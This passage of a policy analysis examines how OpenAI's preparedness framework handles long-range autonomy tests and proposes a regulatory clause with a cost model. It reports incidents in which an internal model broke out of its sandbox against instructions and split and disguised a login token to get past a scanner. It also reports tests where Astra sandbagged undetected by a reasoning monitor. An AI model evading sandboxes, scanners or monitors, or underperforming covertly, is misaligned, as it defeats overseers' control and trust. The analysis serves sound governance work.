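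Sharing a test can make it less useful, however, because models may learn the answers in training. In one task from the public ExploitBench, OpenAI saw Astra fail to exploit the flaw it was given and instead use a different flaw from 2024 that it recalled. A neutral body could keep the test data secret and test every developer's models itself. Most of the material for such tests could come from outside AI companies. For three new biology tests, OpenAI used unpublished experimental data from outside scientists, including measurements of how three bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals.

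### What OpenAI built for long-range autonomy

OpenAI's research categories could show the effect of a lenient rule, because a capability stays in them without a threshold until it is "measurable." When OpenAI created the five categories in 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company was working on threat models and advanced evaluations for all of them.

In February 2026, OpenAI listed better measurement of long-range autonomy among the work it was accelerating. In March, it again relied on TerminalBench when it decided that GPT-5.4 Thinking had not shown this ability. It also cited the trouble similar models had staying coherent and keeping to a goal when its own staff used them. But the strongest earlier evidence of a lack of autonomy, GPT-5.3-Codex's failure to solve any challenge on CyScenarioBench, had already weakened. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five of 11 challenges,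 with an average success rate of 11 percent. In April, OpenAI again cited TerminalBench and the limits it had seen in internal use, this time for GPT-5.5.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's tests had missed. They involved an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post some results only on Slack, but the public contest it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner stopped it from using a login token, so it split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together later.

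OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

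These evaluations are useful, but they test whether a model behaves well during long tasks, not whether it could carry out a harmful plan by itself. Because they are based on past incidents, they can also easily miss many new kinds of failure. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi compares repeatedly patching the latest problem to sitting on a time bomb, which is a little harsh, since OpenAI also added general monitoring.

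By September, OpenAI hardly needed a precise test of autonomy. The Astra system card gives the model's hacking ability and its "ability to act autonomously" as the reasons the framework required safeguards for internal use. In the test against a hardened browser, experts could supervise Astra for safety but not give it ideas or direct its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also solved nine of ten challenges in CyScenarioBench. Even so, the card's assessment of dangerous capabilities contains no separate evaluation or threshold for long-range autonomy.

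Testing in the other research categories has been uneven. Apollo Research tested several models for sandbagging, and OpenAI then tested whether it could catch Astra sandbagging. Testers told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. It also tested whether Astra could undermine safeguards, for instance by escaping from ten deliberately flawed sandboxes. But the capability assessments for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Astra include no tests of autonomous replication or of help with nuclear weapons.

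### How far this fits the model

The record on long-range autonomy fits the model fairly well until April. OpenAI had no extra obligations while the measurement was missing, and it relied on the same proxy for three AI models in a row. It built the new evaluations after pausing access to a useful model, when it had something to gain from them. This resembles suspended permission, although the incidents also showed OpenAI what to test for, which must have made the evaluations easier to build.

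OpenAI's work on tests in the tracked categories also fits this pattern. It has retired two tests for High hacking ability because they had become too easy for models, and it is considering retiring two of its four High tests in biology for the same reason. It has also built or adopted harder hacking tests and three new tests for Critical ability in biology. OpenAI already applies the High safeguards to its leading models, so another High test would change little. A finding of Critical ability can require a halt to development, so a result at that level matters much more to the company.

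However, a simpler explanation is that as models improve, people most need to know about the next level of danger, so a company that cared only about safety would also move its tests there. We cannot tell from OpenAI's publications whether it acted for this reason or to avoid costs.

The work on sandbagging is evidence against the simplest version of the model. OpenAI had no threshold for sandbagging and could have avoided the embarrassing result about Astra by not looking for it. Apollo's existing tests probably made the work easier, and sandbagging threatens the value of every other test that OpenAI runs. Employees' concern about safety and the company's reputation presumably matter as well. The model leaves out these factors, so it is better at predicting which tests a developer short of time will neglect than whether the developer will build any.

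### A sample clause

The following clause uses the strict default at first and puts some permission on hold later.

> If no approved test has shown that a model is below the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards for that threshold before it releases the model or uses it widely inside the company. Within six months, the developer completes a test that an outside panel has approved in advance. If it misses the deadline, it may offer its next, more capable model only to vetted customers until it completes the test. The panel may extend the deadline by up to six months at a time if the developer made a serious attempt and could not have succeeded. The safeguards stay in place during any extension.

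Suppose again that a test costs 20 and the safeguards cost 100 over the model's lifetime, including 25 in the first six months. Limiting the next model to vetted customers costs the developer 50. If the developer completes the test at the end of the six months, it can drop the safeguards on a harmless model and save the remaining 75. Its expected costs are as follows:

| What the developer does | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.9 |
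|---|---|---|
| Completes the test on time | 67.5 | 112.5 |
| Tries, fails and gets an extension | 120 | 120 |
| Makes no attempt and misses the deadline | 150 | 150 |
| Persuades the panel of an inability that is not real | 100 | 100 |

The developer now tests at both probabilities and has a reason to try building a test even when it might not succeed. At a *q* of 0.3, an attempt with a one in four chance of producing a test costs about 107 on average, compared with 150 for doing nothing. The same attempt was not worth making under the plain strict default.

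The stricter duty does not have to be a halt, because a penalty of 20 would be enough to make the attempt worthwhile in all of these cases. A much larger penalty would mainly increase the pressure to pass off a weak test as valid, which is why the panel has to approve the test first.

The interim safeguards make the panel's job easier because they leave developers less to gain by pretending that they cannot test. A developer with a *q* of 0.3 loses money by pretending, and one with a *q* of 0.9 saves only 12.5. If the duty were suspended during an extension, pretending would save far more. The panel will sometimes misjudge an excuse, but the safeguards protect people when it does. The panel should still see budgets and failed prototypes, and ask for more evidence at each extension, since a developer could otherwise renew the same excuse for years.

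At a *q* of 0.9, the clause costs the developer 12.5 more than keeping the safeguards would. This is worthwhile if the test also helps with later models or other companies' models. If it does not, the clause could let the developer end the matter by accepting a formal finding that the model has crossed the threshold, along with every duty that follows. The developer could then no longer leave a model "treated as" dangerous indefinitely.

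In a voluntary framework, the developer could delete the clause in the fifth month. Preventing this would require a law or a notice period for changes.

If the clause had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have needed misalignment safeguards for internal use from the start and an approved test of long-range autonomy by 5 August 2026. The newer models involved in the Hugging Face incident in July would have had later deadlines. No deadline would have passed by then, so only the interim safeguards could have affected the incident.
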